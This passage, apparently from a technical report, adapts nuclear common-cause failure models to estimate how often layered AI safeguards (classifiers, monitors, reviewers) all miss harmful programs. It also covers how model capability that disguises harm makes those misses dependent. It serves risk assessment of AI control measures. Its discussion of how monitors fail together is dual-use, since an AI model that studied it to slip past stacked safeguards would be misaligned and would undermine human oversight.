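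A also shares a smaller fraction of its misses in the smaller group, 0.075 instead of 0.10. Ratio parameters are specific to a group size, so an analyst can't use a β measured on two safeguards for a group of three without adjusting it. Schroeder (2015), in *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling*, describes nuclear software that rescales the estimates for groups of up to sixteen components.

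### Alpha factors

The alpha-factor model counts events instead of component failures. α_k is the share of all failure events in the group that involve exactly k components. The tally contains 339 events, so

α_1 = 324/339 = 0.956,

α_2 = 9/339 = 0.027,

α_3 = 6/339 = 0.018.

The alphas always add up to 1. Here α_2 and α_3 together are about 0.044, below the β of 0.10, because an event that defeats all three safeguards counts once in the alphas and three times among the individual misses. Treating α_2 + α_3 as β would understate the dependence by more than half.

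In terms of the basic parameters, there are (m choose k) sets of size k, so

α_k = (m choose k)Q_k / [the sum, for j from 1 to m, of (m choose j)Q_j].

To recover Q_k, the analyst has to turn shares of events back into shares of misses. An event of size k contains k misses, and the average event contains α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m of them. In the tally this is 360/339, or 1.062. The fraction of misses that belong to events of size k is therefore kα_k/α_t. Multiplying by Q_t gives the probability that A misses in an event of that size, and dividing by the number of such sets containing A gives

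Q_k = [k / (m−1 choose k−1)] × (α_k/α_t) × Q_t.

For three safeguards, Q_1 = (α_1/α_t)Q_t, Q_2 = (α_2/α_t)Q_t and Q_3 = (3α_3/α_t)Q_t. In the example, these are 0.027, 0.00075 and 0.0015, which again give a joint failure probability of 0.00158.

The same reasoning converts between the two sets of parameters for a group of three.

| From alphas to Greek letters | From Greek letters to alphas |
|---|---|
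| β = (2α_2 + 3α_3) / (α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3) | α_1 = 6(1 − β) / (6 − 3β − βγ) |
| γ = 3α_3 / (2α_2 + 3α_3) | α_2 = 3β(1 − γ) / (6 − 3β − βγ) |
| | α_3 = 2βγ / (6 − 3β − βγ) |

If the two models always give the same results, the reason to prefer one must be practical. Stott and colleagues explain that an analyst can estimate the alphas from counts of failure events without knowing the number of demands, which the nuclear database does not record. Schroeder adds that rigorous estimators for the beta factor and the Greek letters are hard to obtain, and that analysts can calculate the Greek letters from the alphas instead.

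### Staggered and non-staggered testing

The formula for Q_k above assumes non-staggered testing, in which engineers test the whole group together. In staggered testing, they test one component at a time, and test the others immediately only if the first one fails. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) explains that American nuclear plants test their emergency diesel generators this way so that backup power stays available during the test.

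The schedule changes how often shared failures appear in the record. A cause that defeats A and B can come to light when engineers test A, and it has another chance when they test B. Over a full round of tests, an event of size k gets k chances to appear, while non-staggered testing gives it only one. Staggered records therefore contain proportionally more shared failures. If the alphas come straight from such a record, the correct formula is

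Q_k = [1 / (m−1 choose k−1)] × α_k × Q_t.

For three safeguards, Q_1 = α_1Q_t, Q_2 = ½α_2Q_t and Q_3 = α_3Q_t. With these alphas, β is α_2 + α_3 and γ is α_3/(α_2 + α_3).

An AI developer could produce a staggered record by giving each of the 4,000 demands to one safeguard chosen at random, and to the other two only if the first misses. The developer would then find about a third of the 324 single misses (108), two thirds of the nine shared pairs (6) and all six complete failures. These counts give alphas of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the staggered formula gives the same Q_3 of 0.0015.

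Errors arise when the alphas and the formula come from different schemes.

| Source of the alphas | Formula | Probability that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-staggered | Non-staggered | 0.0016 |
| Staggered | Staggered | 0.0016 |
| Non-staggered | Staggered | 0.0006 |
| Staggered | Non-staggered | 0.0040 |

NASA's Constellation programme ran into this problem when its analysts could not agree on a scheme. The programme let each team choose the formula that matched how it would test its hardware, although every team took its alphas from the same nuclear data. Stott and colleagues point out that the teams using the staggered formula got lower risk estimates only because of the arithmetic, and recommend the non-staggered formula in every case. The NRC's risk models, by contrast, assume that all the data came from staggered tests, according to Schroeder.

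As a compromise, Degonish proposes always using the non-staggered formula but correcting the alphas when there is good reason to think the failures came from staggered tests. The correction divides each count by k. For failures to start in pairs of diesel generators, the record contained one complete shared failure and about 145 single ones, which gives an α_2 of 0.0068 uncorrected and 0.0034 corrected.

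The factor of k is easy to leave out of these calculations. Degonish's own table of shared-failure probabilities appears to omit it from the non-staggered formula. For generators that fail to start, the table gives 0.0000191, but the formula gives 0.0000382.

The non-staggered formula is the natural choice for AI safeguards that face every demand together. Nuclear analysts treat a non-staggered test as a stand-in for an emergency that calls on every component at once. AI developers can test simultaneous demand directly by running every safeguard on every test case. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* does something close to this, comparing the verdicts of several layers on the same 431 cases that should have been blocked.

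Logs from real use can be harder to interpret, because a system may stop as soon as one safeguard catches a demand, so later safeguards never score it. The log then gives A's miss rate and B's miss rate on the demands A missed, which is enough to calculate joint failure for that order of safeguards. It doesn't show how often B would miss demands that A caught, so neither formula can be used. To estimate the ratio parameters from real use, a developer would have to let all the safeguards score each demand, even after one has blocked it.

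Staggering can also reduce risk in a way that neither formula captures. Stott and colleagues note that different technicians may test the components in separate sessions, so one person's mistake is less likely to affect them all. Similarly, a developer could have different people update A, B and C on different days, so one bad threshold would be less likely to reach every safeguard. Any such benefit should appear as a lower β or γ, supported by evidence, rather than as a switch to the staggered formula.

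### What the models assume

The symmetry assumption behind all three models also includes Rausand's condition that removing some components leaves the others' failure probabilities unchanged. The calculation for removing C relied on this condition. It could easily be false for AI safeguards, for example if monitor B takes classifier A's score as an input, or if a human reviewer becomes more careful after learning that a monitor is offline.

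The models also treat the ratio parameters as constants, but each is an average over many causes, some of which spread more readily than others. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate alphas by cause for one class of nuclear equipment. The overall α_2 was 0.0107, but it was 0.0194 for failures caused by human error and 0.0347 for those caused by the environment. If environmental causes became a larger part of the mix, the overall α_2 would rise even if no cause spread more readily than before. An analyst who reuses old ratios for AI safeguards therefore assumes that the mix of causes has stayed much the same.

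A further assumption is that shared failures are discrete events, each defeating a definite set of components. The logging fault that hides part of a program fits this description, but a demand that is merely difficult does not, because it raises every safeguard's chance of a miss without determining which ones will fail. If A and B miss a hard demand and C catches it, the analyst has to count either one shared event or two separate ones, and there may be no fact that settles which is correct. This is a serious problem for AI safeguards, because the difficulty of eliciting each behaviour accounted for most of the association between defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*.

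Finally, the formulas are most accurate when failures are rare, because they add probabilities that overlap. The resulting error is usually tolerable. With β at 0.10, the beta-factor formulas overstate a safeguard's total miss probability by about 0.3% when Q_t is 0.03, and by about 4% when Q_t is 0.4.

Coincidences cause more trouble, because a tester who sees only the verdicts can't tell them from shared failures. In the tally, independent misses by two safeguards would fall on the same demand about nine times in 4,000, which is as often as a shared cause defeats a pair. The tester would count about 18 pairs as shared failures and roughly double α_2. This is less of a problem for nuclear engineers because a diesel generator fails to start only about twice in a thousand attempts, so two independent failures coincide about five times in a million. For safeguards that miss a third of all demands,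 coincidences would far outnumber shared failures.

### Choosing a model

The beta-factor model is enough when the analyst only wants an upper bound on the probability that every safeguard misses. It treats every shared miss as a miss by all the safeguards, which gives the highest probability possible for a given β, at least when miss probabilities are reasonably small. In the example, it gives 0.0030, while the true value is 0.0016. If the higher figure is acceptable, the analyst doesn't need to estimate γ. The bound holds only if β includes misses that a safeguard shares with any other member of the group. An analyst who counts only misses by every safeguard would set β at 0.05 and get 0.00152, slightly below the true value.

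The other two models are better when partial failures matter, as they do when deciding whether to add a safeguard or when the system needs more than one safeguard to work. Suppose the developer wants fewer false alarms and blocks a program only if at least two of A, B and C object to it. A harmful program now gets through whenever two safeguards miss it, with probability

3Q_1² + 3Q_2 + Q_3 = 0.0059.

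The beta-factor model sets Q_2 to zero and gives 0.0052. This value is no longer an upper bound, because the model replaces pair failures with a smaller number of complete failures, which makes this system look safer than it is.

The choice between the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models depends on the form of the evidence. Alphas suit an analyst with counts of failure events. Greek letters may suit one who relies on expert judgement, since people can discuss γ by asking how likely a third safeguard is to miss a program when one cause has already defeated two. Strictly, γ is the probability that a particular safeguard's failure, if shared with at least one of the other two, extends to both. The two probabilities can differ. In the tally, six of the fifteen shared events were complete failures, or 40%, while γ is 50%. The analyst should tell the experts which probability to estimate.

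## Testing the models against safeguards that weaken with capability

The calculations so far treated each safeguard's miss probability as a single known number. Here it depends on the AI model's capability level c, which the analyst does not know exactly. Safeguards A, B and C are still interchangeable, and at any fixed c they miss independently, each with probability p(c). They have no other connection, such as a faulty logging service or a common supplier, so any tendency to fail together comes from capability alone. The test is whether the ratio parameters can describe that tendency.

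At level c, all three safeguards miss with probability p(c)³. An analyst who is unsure of c has to average over the possible levels, weighting each by its probability. If E[ ] stands for that average, then

- one particular safeguard misses with probability Q_t = E[p],
- two particular safeguards both miss with probability E[p²],
- all three miss with probability E[p³].

The analyst has to cube the miss probability p at each capability level and then average the results. Averaging p first and then cubing gives Q_t³, the figure for independent safeguards. This is too low whenever p varies, because levels with a high miss probability contribute much more to the average of the cubes.

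In reliability engineering, *A Framework for Dependent Failure Analysis* (Hughes, 1988) treated a component's failure probability as a variable that changes with its "environment", which included the quality of its maintenance and manufacture as well as factors such as temperature. For AI safeguards, the capability of the model they monitor would be another such factor.

### Two capability levels

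To use invented numbers, suppose a developer is about to release a new model that has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being much more capable. Each safeguard misses 1% of demands if the model is ordinary and 21% if it is much more capable.

| | Ordinary model | Capable model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| One safeguard misses | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
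| Two particular safeguards miss | 0.0001 | 0.0441 | 0.0045 |
| All three miss | 0.000001 | 0.009261 | 0.000927 |

If the safeguards missed independently with an average probability of 0.03, all three would miss with probability 0.000027. The true figure is 34 times higher, and the capable model accounts for 99.9% of it.

The misses are dependent because each one raises the probability that the model is capable. Before the first demand, that probability is 10%. If A misses, it rises to 0.021/0.03, or 70%, so B misses with probability 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.15. If B also misses, it rises to 98%, and C misses with probability 0.206. The probability that all three miss is therefore 0.03 × 0.15 × 0.206 = 0.000927, as before.

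The two joint probabilities also have a useful general form:

E[p²] = Q_t² + Var(p),

E[p³] = Q_t³ + 3Q_t Var(p) + M_3.

Var(p) is the variance of p across capability levels, and M_3 is the third central moment of p, the average of (p − Q_t)³. M_3 is positive when p is usually a little below its average and occasionally far above it. In the example, Var(p) is 0.0036 and M_3 is 0.000576. The three terms of E[p³] are therefore 0.000027, 0.000324 and 0.000576, so most of the joint failure probability comes from the small chance of a very capable model.

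*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a similar formula for an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. The probability that a flaw escapes is the product of the two systems' average failure rates plus the covariance between the two rates. The formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee's work on software, where the quantity that varies is input difficulty.

When capability affects every safeguard in the same way, it always increases joint failure, because the change is a variance and cannot be negative. When it affects two safeguards differently, the change is a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that ordinary and capable models are equally likely, and that safeguard A misses 1% of demands from the ordinary model and 21% from the capable one. Safeguard B, a monitor the developer upgrades along with the model, misses 21% from the ordinary model and 1% from the capable one. Each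 misses 11% on average, but both miss the same demand with probability 0.0021. That is about a sixth of the independent figure of 0.0121, and no β between 0 and 1 can produce it.

### Fitting the ratio parameters

An analyst who knew only the averages in the table might try the beta-factor model first. For two safeguards to fail together with probability 0.0045, β has to satisfy

0.03β + (0.03(1 − β))² = 0.0045,

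which gives β = 0.127. The model then predicts that all three safeguards fail together with probability 0.0038, about four times the true figure. Once a shared cause has defeated A and B, the model assumes that C is certain to miss as well, but even a capable model gets past C only 21% of the time.

Other common-cause models can also agree on pairs of components but differ widely on larger groups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several failure models set to the same pairwise beta factor. In systems of 30 components with a pairwise beta of 50%, the average number of components that fail at the first failure ranges from 1.9 to 15, depending on the model.

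The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models have enough parameters to match all three averages. The match requires

Q_1 = 0.0231, Q_2 = 0.0031 and Q_3 = 0.0007,

which correspond to β = 0.231 and γ = 0.101. The equivalent alphas, for non-staggered tests, are 0.873, 0.118 and 0.009. With these values, the models reproduce the single, pair and triple miss probabilities exactly.

This match is unsurprising, since three adjustable parameters can often match three numbers. The fitted model also misdescribes the causes of failure. An α_2 of 0.118 means that about one failure event in eight defeats exactly two safeguards through a shared cause, but the example contains no such cause. When A and B miss a demand and C catches it, the three safeguards have acted separately on the output of a model that was probably capable.

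### What happens when the capability level changes

The fit is exact while the analyst gives a 10% chance that the AI model is the capable one. If the developer releases the AI model and it proves capable, but the analyst leaves Q_t at 0.03, the fitted failure models still give a joint failure probability of 0.000927. The true probability is 0.009261, so the analyst understates the risk tenfold at the capability level where it matters most.

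A more careful analyst remeasures the safeguards and updates Q_t to 0.21, but keeps the old β and γ. Engineers normally use ratio models this way, as O'Connor and Mosleh explain. The table shows the resulting estimates at several capability levels. The true probability in each row is Q_t³, because the safeguards miss independently at any given level.

| Q_t at the known level | True probability that all three miss | Probability with β = 0.231 and γ = 0.101 | Overstatement |
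|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00026 | 257 times |
| 0.03 | 0.000027 | 0.00093 | 34 times |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0052 | 5.2 times |
| 0.21 | 0.0093 | 0.0197 | 2.1 times |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 1.03 times |

The result is about twice the true figure for the capable model, which many analysts would accept as a safety margin, but more than 250 times the true figure for the ordinary model. The beta-factor model overstates the risk even more, by a factor of about 3.5 for the capable model and nearly 1,300 for the ordinary one.

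The errors differ because the true probability and the ratio models' result grow at different rates. The true probability is proportional to the cube of Q_t. When Q_t is small, the ratio models' result consists mainly of Q_3 = βγQ_t, which is proportional to Q_t itself. If the miss probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the true probability of joint failure rises by a factor of eight, while the ratio models' result rises by a factor of about 2.2. Between the ordinary and capable models, the factors are 9,261 and 76. The ratio models therefore overstate the risk from today's model and understate how much the risk would rise with a more capable one.

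An analyst could also try to combine the methods by applying the fitted ratios at each capability level and averaging over the levels. That gives 0.9 × 0.00026 + 0.1 × 0.0197, or about 0.0022, which is 2.4 times the true average. The calculation counts capability twice, once in the changing Q_t and again in the ratios, which already include the effect of uncertainty about capability.

Nuclear engineers have a milder version of this problem. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) note in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that common-cause parameters are slow to reflect replaced equipment, digital upgrades and better maintenance. But plants change more slowly than AI models, and a new pump rarely makes a plant's other pumps much more likely to fail.

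### What the fitted ratios measure

In the example, capability changes only Q_t. Once the capability level is known, the correct value of β is zero for both the ordinary model and the capable one, so the fitted value of 0.231 is wrong for both.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes a related distinction for groups of AI-written programs that vote on an answer. It measures how often the vote is correct separately from how much of the expected benefit of redundancy the group achieves. Weak programs can fail often even if their failures are fairly independent, and strong programs can succeed often even if voting helps them little. Similarly, three safeguards can become dangerously weak against a capable model while staying just as independent of one another, and an analyst who tracks only the ratio parameters would miss the change.

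The fitted β describes the analyst's uncertainty about the model's capability level. Suppose the analyst learns that the chance of a capable model is 1% instead of 10%. The safeguards still miss 1% of demands from an ordinary model and 21% from a capable one, but Q_t falls to 0.012 and the fitted β falls from 0.23 to 0.06. If the analyst learns the capability level for certain, β falls to zero.

A β that represents a real shared fault, by contrast, will remain even after the analyst has learned everything about the AI model's capability. If a logging service cuts off one file in a thousand, the safeguards that depend on it will still fail together, and only a repair or a second logging service will remove that dependence. A reviewer who sees a β of 0.23 therefore needs to know whether better information about capability would eliminate it. If it would, spending money to separate the safeguards,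 for example by using different suppliers or servers, will not reduce it.

### Records from one model and from many

A deployed model has one capability level at any one time, so its failure record contains no sign of the dependence that uncertainty about capability creates. Suppose ten models, nine ordinary and one capable, each face 100,000 demands. The expected counts are as follows.

| Record | Misses by each safeguard | Misses shared by a given pair | Misses by all three | Misses by all three if independent |
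|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The capable model | 21,000 | 4,410 | 926 | 926 |
| All ten models together | 30,000 | 4,500 | 927 | 27 |

For any single AI model, the safeguards miss independently. The pooled record still contains 34 times as many triple misses as independence predicts, because one capable model produced 926 of the 927. An analyst who saw only the pooled record might search for a shared fault that does not exist.

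Analysts of common-cause failures routinely pool data because shared failures are rare. Pooling can also happen by accident, since a year-long log may span several model releases or combine a small model with a large one. Giving the same model better tools or more computing time could also raise its effective capability partway through the log. An analyst who wants to know how the safeguards behave at one capability level should split the log wherever the model, its tools or its computing time changes.

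A developer can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the joint failure probability will stay low because today's model has shown no dependence. The record of an ordinary model is consistent with independence, but it gives no information about what p will be for the next model. The developer could have 100,000 clean demands and still face a 10% chance that the next release makes joint failure thousands of times more likely.

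Unlike a shock, capability also links failures on different demands. If A misses a demand on Monday, the chance that B misses a different demand on Tuesday rises from 3% to 15%, just as it would for the same demand, because both misses depend on the same unknown capability level. A brief logging fault on Monday would not change the analyst's estimate for Tuesday. The analyst can distinguish the two causes by comparing A's and B's verdicts on the same demands, then on randomly mismatched demands from the same model. If A and B miss together equally often in both comparisons, a shared fault on individual demands does not explain the joint misses.

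This link affects the total risk over many demands. If each demand independently had a joint failure probability of 0.000927, the chance of at least one joint failure in 1,000 demands would be 60%. In the example it is about 10%, because an ordinary model would almost certainly cause none, while a capable model would cause about nine. The expected number of joint failures is the same in both cases, but a developer should prepare for them differently. An early joint failure would be bad luck if failures were independent, but when capability is uncertain it is strong evidence that many more will follow.

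Differences in difficulty between demands also make safeguard failures dependent, and these differences do appear in a single model's record. Suppose half of an ordinary model's demands are so easy that no safeguard misses them, and each safeguard independently misses 2% of the rest. Each still misses 1% overall, but all three miss the same demand with probability 0.5 × 0.02³, or 0.000004, which is four times p³. Therefore, even at a known capability level, p(c)³ underestimates the probability that all three fail when some demands are harder than others for every safeguard.

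The total excess of shared misses over independence, for two safeguards with the same miss probability, is

E[joint misses by two safeguards] − Q_t² = average covariance within a level + Var(p) between levels.

Experiments on a fixed set of systems measure only the first term. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied about 115. The programs did not change during the test, so uncertainty about their quality cannot explain the excess. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also kept its system fixed, testing all its jailbreak defences on one target model. Both experiments could find strong dependence within a level without measuring the variation between levels.

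### A case that needs a negative probability

The worked example at least allowed an exact fit, but some other beliefs about capability do not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each safeguard misses half of all demands, and a 10% chance that the AI model is too weak to disguise anything, so no safeguard ever misses. As before, the safeguards miss independently at each capability level.

The simplified formulas for Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3 are unreliable at such high miss probabilities, so this case needs an exact calculation. Imagine that independent shocks can strike on each demand: one for each safeguard, one for each pair and one for all three. A safeguard catches the demand only if none of the shocks that could defeat it occurs. Let S_k be the probability that k particular safeguards all catch the demand. Then

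S_1 = (1 − Q_1)(1 − Q_2)²(1 − Q_3),

S_2 = (1 − Q_1)²(1 − Q_2)³(1 − Q_3),

S_3 = (1 − Q_1)³(1 − Q_2)³(1 − Q_3).

Solving for the shock that defeats all three gives

Q_3 = 1 − S_1³S_3 / S_2³.

Here S_1 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, S_2 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and S_3 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2125. The formula gives Q_3 = −0.03. A probability cannot be negative, so no set of independent shocks can reproduce this example.

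Shocks to single safeguards and pairs already produce too many triple failures. All three safeguards miss together with probability 0.9 × 0.5³, or 0.1125. If the analyst sets Q_3 to zero and chooses Q_1 and Q_2 to match the single and pair miss probabilities, coincidences between those shocks make all three miss with probability 0.119. A positive Q_3 would raise this figure, so matching 0.1125 would require a negative Q_3.

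A high miss probability makes the required Q_3 more negative, but Q_3 can be negative without one. If the safeguards miss 5% of demands instead of 50% when the model is capable, the required Q_3 is still about −0.00001. When miss probabilities are small, Q_3 roughly equals M_3, the third central moment, so its sign depends on the shape of the analyst's beliefs. It is positive if the analyst believes capability is usually low and occasionally high, and negative if they believe it is usually high and occasionally low.

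The same safeguards can therefore move from one case to the other as beliefs about the AI model change. In the first example, the capable model had a 10% chance and the exact Q_3 was 0.0007. If the developer raises that chance to 90%, while p remains 0.01 and 0.21 at the two levels, Q_3 becomes −0.001. An analyst would then find that the shock model no longer worked for the same safeguards.

The practical error is small in these examples. The best shock model for the 50% case gives 0.119 instead of 0.1125, which is about 5% too high and therefore conservative. The negative probability matters more as evidence that a change in capability differs in kind from a set of shocks.

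### The general condition for shock models

Mathematicians have worked out exactly when independent shocks can replace a shared, uncertain miss probability. *Multivariate geometric distributions, (logarithmically) monotone sequences, and infinitely divisible laws* (Mai, Scherer and Shenkman, 2020) describes a game with many players and a referee. In each round, the referee picks a coin at random, every remaining player tosses it, and those who get tails drop out. A round corresponds to a demand, the choice of coin corresponds to the capability level, and tails corresponds to a miss.

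Independent shocks can reproduce this game for any number of players only if X = −ln(1 − p) is infinitely divisible, meaning that for every whole number n, X can be written as the sum of n independent random variables with identical distributions. X roughly measures the stress that the model puts on every safeguard during a demand, so that stress must be able to build up from any number of small, independent contributions.

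The condition explains the connection to the standard common-cause models. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* uses the term Lévy-frailty model for one in which all components share a stress that increases over time, and each fails when the stress exceeds its own random tolerance. Components fail independently when the stress rises steadily, but a sudden jump can make several fail at once. The stress follows a Lévy subordinator, a random process that never decreases and whose changes over equal, separate periods are independent and have the same distribution. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for failures in continuous time.

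The beta-factor model fits this framework. In it, stress increases steadily but occasionally jumps to infinity, which defeats every component whatever its tolerance. In terms of capability, this is like assuming that p is usually close to (1 − β)Q_t but rises to 1 on a small fraction of demands, about βQ_t. An AI model that only gets better at disguising harmful programs does not behave that way.

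Capability levels usually fail the condition. If p can take several values but always stays below some limit less than 1, then X varies within a bounded range, and no bounded quantity that varies is infinitely divisible. In the original example, where p is 0.01 or 0.21, an exact fit must therefore become impossible at some group size. It is possible for up to five safeguards, but with six, the event that defeats them all would need a negative probability, about −0.0000016. The amount is negligible, but it confirms that the earlier fit depended on the size of the group.

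The difficulty does not arise with only two safeguards. Mai and colleagues show that a model with independent shocks fits two components whenever their correlation is not negative, and it never is when both share the same p(c). For three components, they give an example much like the one above, in which p is about 0.63 with probability 0.9 and zero otherwise. Any two of the components have a positive correlation of about 0.11, but no model with independent shocks fits all three.

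Both the game and the shock models also assume that every round starts afresh. *Exchangeable exogenous shock models* (2016) connects the constant statistical behaviour of the Lévy process to the memoryless property of shocks, under which a component's survival so far doesn't change its chance of failing next. But a deployed AI model stays the same until the next release, as if the referee kept using one coin round after round. So even a shock model that exactly fits the average results of one demand is wrong about a thousand demands in a row.

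### Re-measuring at each capability level

Defenders of the ratio models can fairly reply that a developer can estimate Q_t, β and γ again for each new AI model by running all the safeguards on the same demands. Apart from sampling error and the rare cases that need a negative probability, a multi-parameter model fitted this way will match the measured rate of joint failure at that capability level, whether the dependence came from hard demands, a shared base model or a faulty logging service. In the two-level example, re-measurement would show that β is zero for both AI models, and the calculated probability of joint failure would be 0.000001 for the ordinary one and 0.0093 for the capable one.

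Re-measurement can also supply an upper bound. If every safeguard's miss probability rises with c, and dependence does not weaken as c rises, then joint failure is most likely for the most capable model the assessment covers. A developer who measures the safeguards against that model can use the result, 0.0093, as an upper bound for every less capable model. If the measurements include only two safeguards at a time, the rate at which both miss is still an upper bound, because all three cannot miss more often than two of them do. For the capable model this bound is 0.0441, almost five times the true value.

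Outdated ratios can still be useful if the analyst corrects Q_t. Using β = 0.231 and γ = 0.101 with the capable model's Q_t gave 0.0197, more than twice the true figure. If a regulator's limit were 0.05, the developer could show that the safeguards met it without estimating new ratios. The simplified formulas keep this safety margin only while Q_t is below about 0.52. Above that, the terms they omit are large enough that the result falls below Q_t³, the figure for independent failures.

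A bound of 0.0093 is over 9,000 times too high for the ordinary model and might lead a developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release unnecessarily. The bound calculated from outdated ratios also fails if dependence increases with capability, as it might when the developer upgrades a monitor to keep pace with the model. The analyst then needs new values of β and γ as well as a new Q_t.

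A developer also cannot take new measurements on a model that does not exist yet. To decide whether to train a more capable model, the developer needs an estimate of p at a capability level nobody has tested. The ratio parameters contain no information about how p changes with c, so the estimate has to come from an explicit model of how p depends on c.

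## Setting the parameters without an operating history

Even when the AI model's capability level is fixed and known, a common-cause model needs values for β, γ or the alphas. Without an operating history for AI safeguards, an analyst has to borrow the values, bound them or ask experts to estimate them.

### From failure reports to alpha factors

American nuclear plants report equipment failures to their regulator and to an industry database. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) uses such reports from 1980 to 1995. It counts failures as a common-cause event if at least two components failed or were degraded through the same cause and coupling mechanism, close enough together in time to endanger the system's task. The failures also had to occur within the component's defined boundary. Two data analysts reviewed each event, then a risk analyst checked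 the results and an outside expert reviewed them.

Many reports are ambiguous, so analysts record each event as an impact vector, which lists how many failures of each size the event is worth. If one cause disables two pumps in a group of four, the vector is (0, 1, 0, 0), meaning one double failure and nothing else. For unclear events, analysts rate how badly each component was degraded, how close together the failures came and how likely they were to share a cause. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, list one event in a group of two with the vector (1.8, 0.1). Two complete failures with a 10% chance of sharing a cause would produce those numbers:

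0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0.1).

An AI developer could code test results in the same way. Suppose safeguards A, B and C all miss a harmful program, and an investigator estimates a 30% chance that a fault in the logging service caused all three misses. If the alternative is three separate misses, the vector is (2.1, 0, 0.3). This avoids forcing a doubtful case into one category, but the result depends on the investigator's estimate.

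Adding up the vectors gives n_k, the number of events in which exactly k components failed. For a group of m components, the estimate is

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_1 includes ordinary independent failures. Marshall and colleagues prefer the alpha factors to the Greek letters because the alphas have a firm basis in statistical sampling, which makes it possible to attach defensible uncertainty ranges to them.

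Components come in groups of different sizes, so analysts also have to convert events from one group size to another, and the choice of method can matter as much as the data. The 2021 study by Ma and colleagues covers 56 events from 1997 to 2015 in which every component in a group failed: 34 in groups of two, 12 in groups of three and 10 in larger groups. The usual mapping method counts the 10 larger events as complete failures of three and assumes that each failure of a pair would have had up to a 50% chance of disabling a third component. At 50%, this gives 39 complete failures of three. Ma and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the share of complete failures at each group size, which gave about 12. With partial failures included, α_3 is about 0.011 using the mapping method and 0.0047 using the fitted curve.

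A failure at one plant may also have little relevance to another. The analyst can multiply the failure's impact vector by an applicability factor between 0 and 1, which reflects whether the same root cause and coupling exist at the second plant. If the cause is half as likely there and the coupling is 40% as strong, the factor is 0.2, and a complete failure counts as a fifth of an event.

Even with borrowed events, a single type of component may have very few shared failures. Analysts therefore combine the counts with a generic prior, a starting distribution pooled from many kinds of equipment. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about proportions that add up to 1. It gives each alpha a weight, A_k, and the weights act like counts of events that the analyst has already seen. After new events arrive, the average estimate is

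α_k = (A_k + n_k) / (total weight + total number of new events).

### A shrinking record

The latest American estimates use data from 2006 to 2020. In a 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues describe three sets of alphas calculated from those data: one with generic priors, one with priors specific to a cause, and one with priors specific to a type of component. They prefer the third set and plan to use component-specific priors in the next update, on data from 2011 to 2025.

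Ma and colleagues also warn that the estimates are getting harder to make because shared failures are becoming rarer. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about 3. Only two of the 13 disabled a whole group. They think meaningful estimates from so few events may require a new method. An AI developer starts with even less data and has no earlier decades to draw on.

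Ratios also transfer poorly between kinds of equipment, as component-specific priors show. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) provides priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. For pumps, the average alphas for shared failures are 40–70% below the generic values, but for strainers they are two to three times the generic values. The strainer values are therefore more than three times the pump values, although both operate in the same industry under the same regulator.

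### What a generic prior contributes

With no events, the updating formula returns the prior. The 1998 generic prior for groups of three, from the guideline NUREG/CR-5485, has weights of 15.2, 0.3872 and 0.4128. They add up to 16, so the average α_3 is 0.4128/16, or 0.0258. An analyst who applies this prior to three untested AI safeguards will report that value, and readers could mistake a summary of nuclear plant equipment failures for an estimate for the safeguards.

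Suppose that tests of the safeguards produce ten failure events: four single misses, two double misses and four triple misses. The new weights are 19.2, 2.3872 and 4.4128, and α_3 rises to 4.4128/26, or 0.17. The ten events alone would give 0.40. The prior from nuclear equipment lowers the estimate by more than half because it counts as sixteen events and the tests count as ten.

The weight of sixteen depends on the average alphas, not on how much data the prior contains or how relevant the equipment is to AI. Ma and colleagues explain that the method behind the priors keeps the average value of each alpha and otherwise makes the distribution as uncertain as possible. For small alphas, this produces a heavier prior when shared failures are rarer. In groups of two, for example, a 2010 white paper turned about 2,200 failure events into a prior with a weight of 27, while the 2021 study turned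 about 3,000 into one with a weight of only 23 because its average α_2 was higher.

The newer priors make the problem worse for AI. In the 2021 study, the weights for groups of three are 57.98, 0.851 and 0.277, which total 59, so the average α_3 is 0.0047, less than a fifth of the 1998 value. The table below shows how the choice of prior affects three safeguards that each face every demand and miss 3% of them.

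| Prior | α_3 before the tests | α_3 after ten events | Chance that one cause defeats all three, before | The same chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 generic, total weight 16 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.0022 | 0.011 |
| 2021 generic, total weight 59 | 0.0047 | 0.062 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Weight of 1 on each alpha, total 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| None | – | 0.40 | – | 0.018 |

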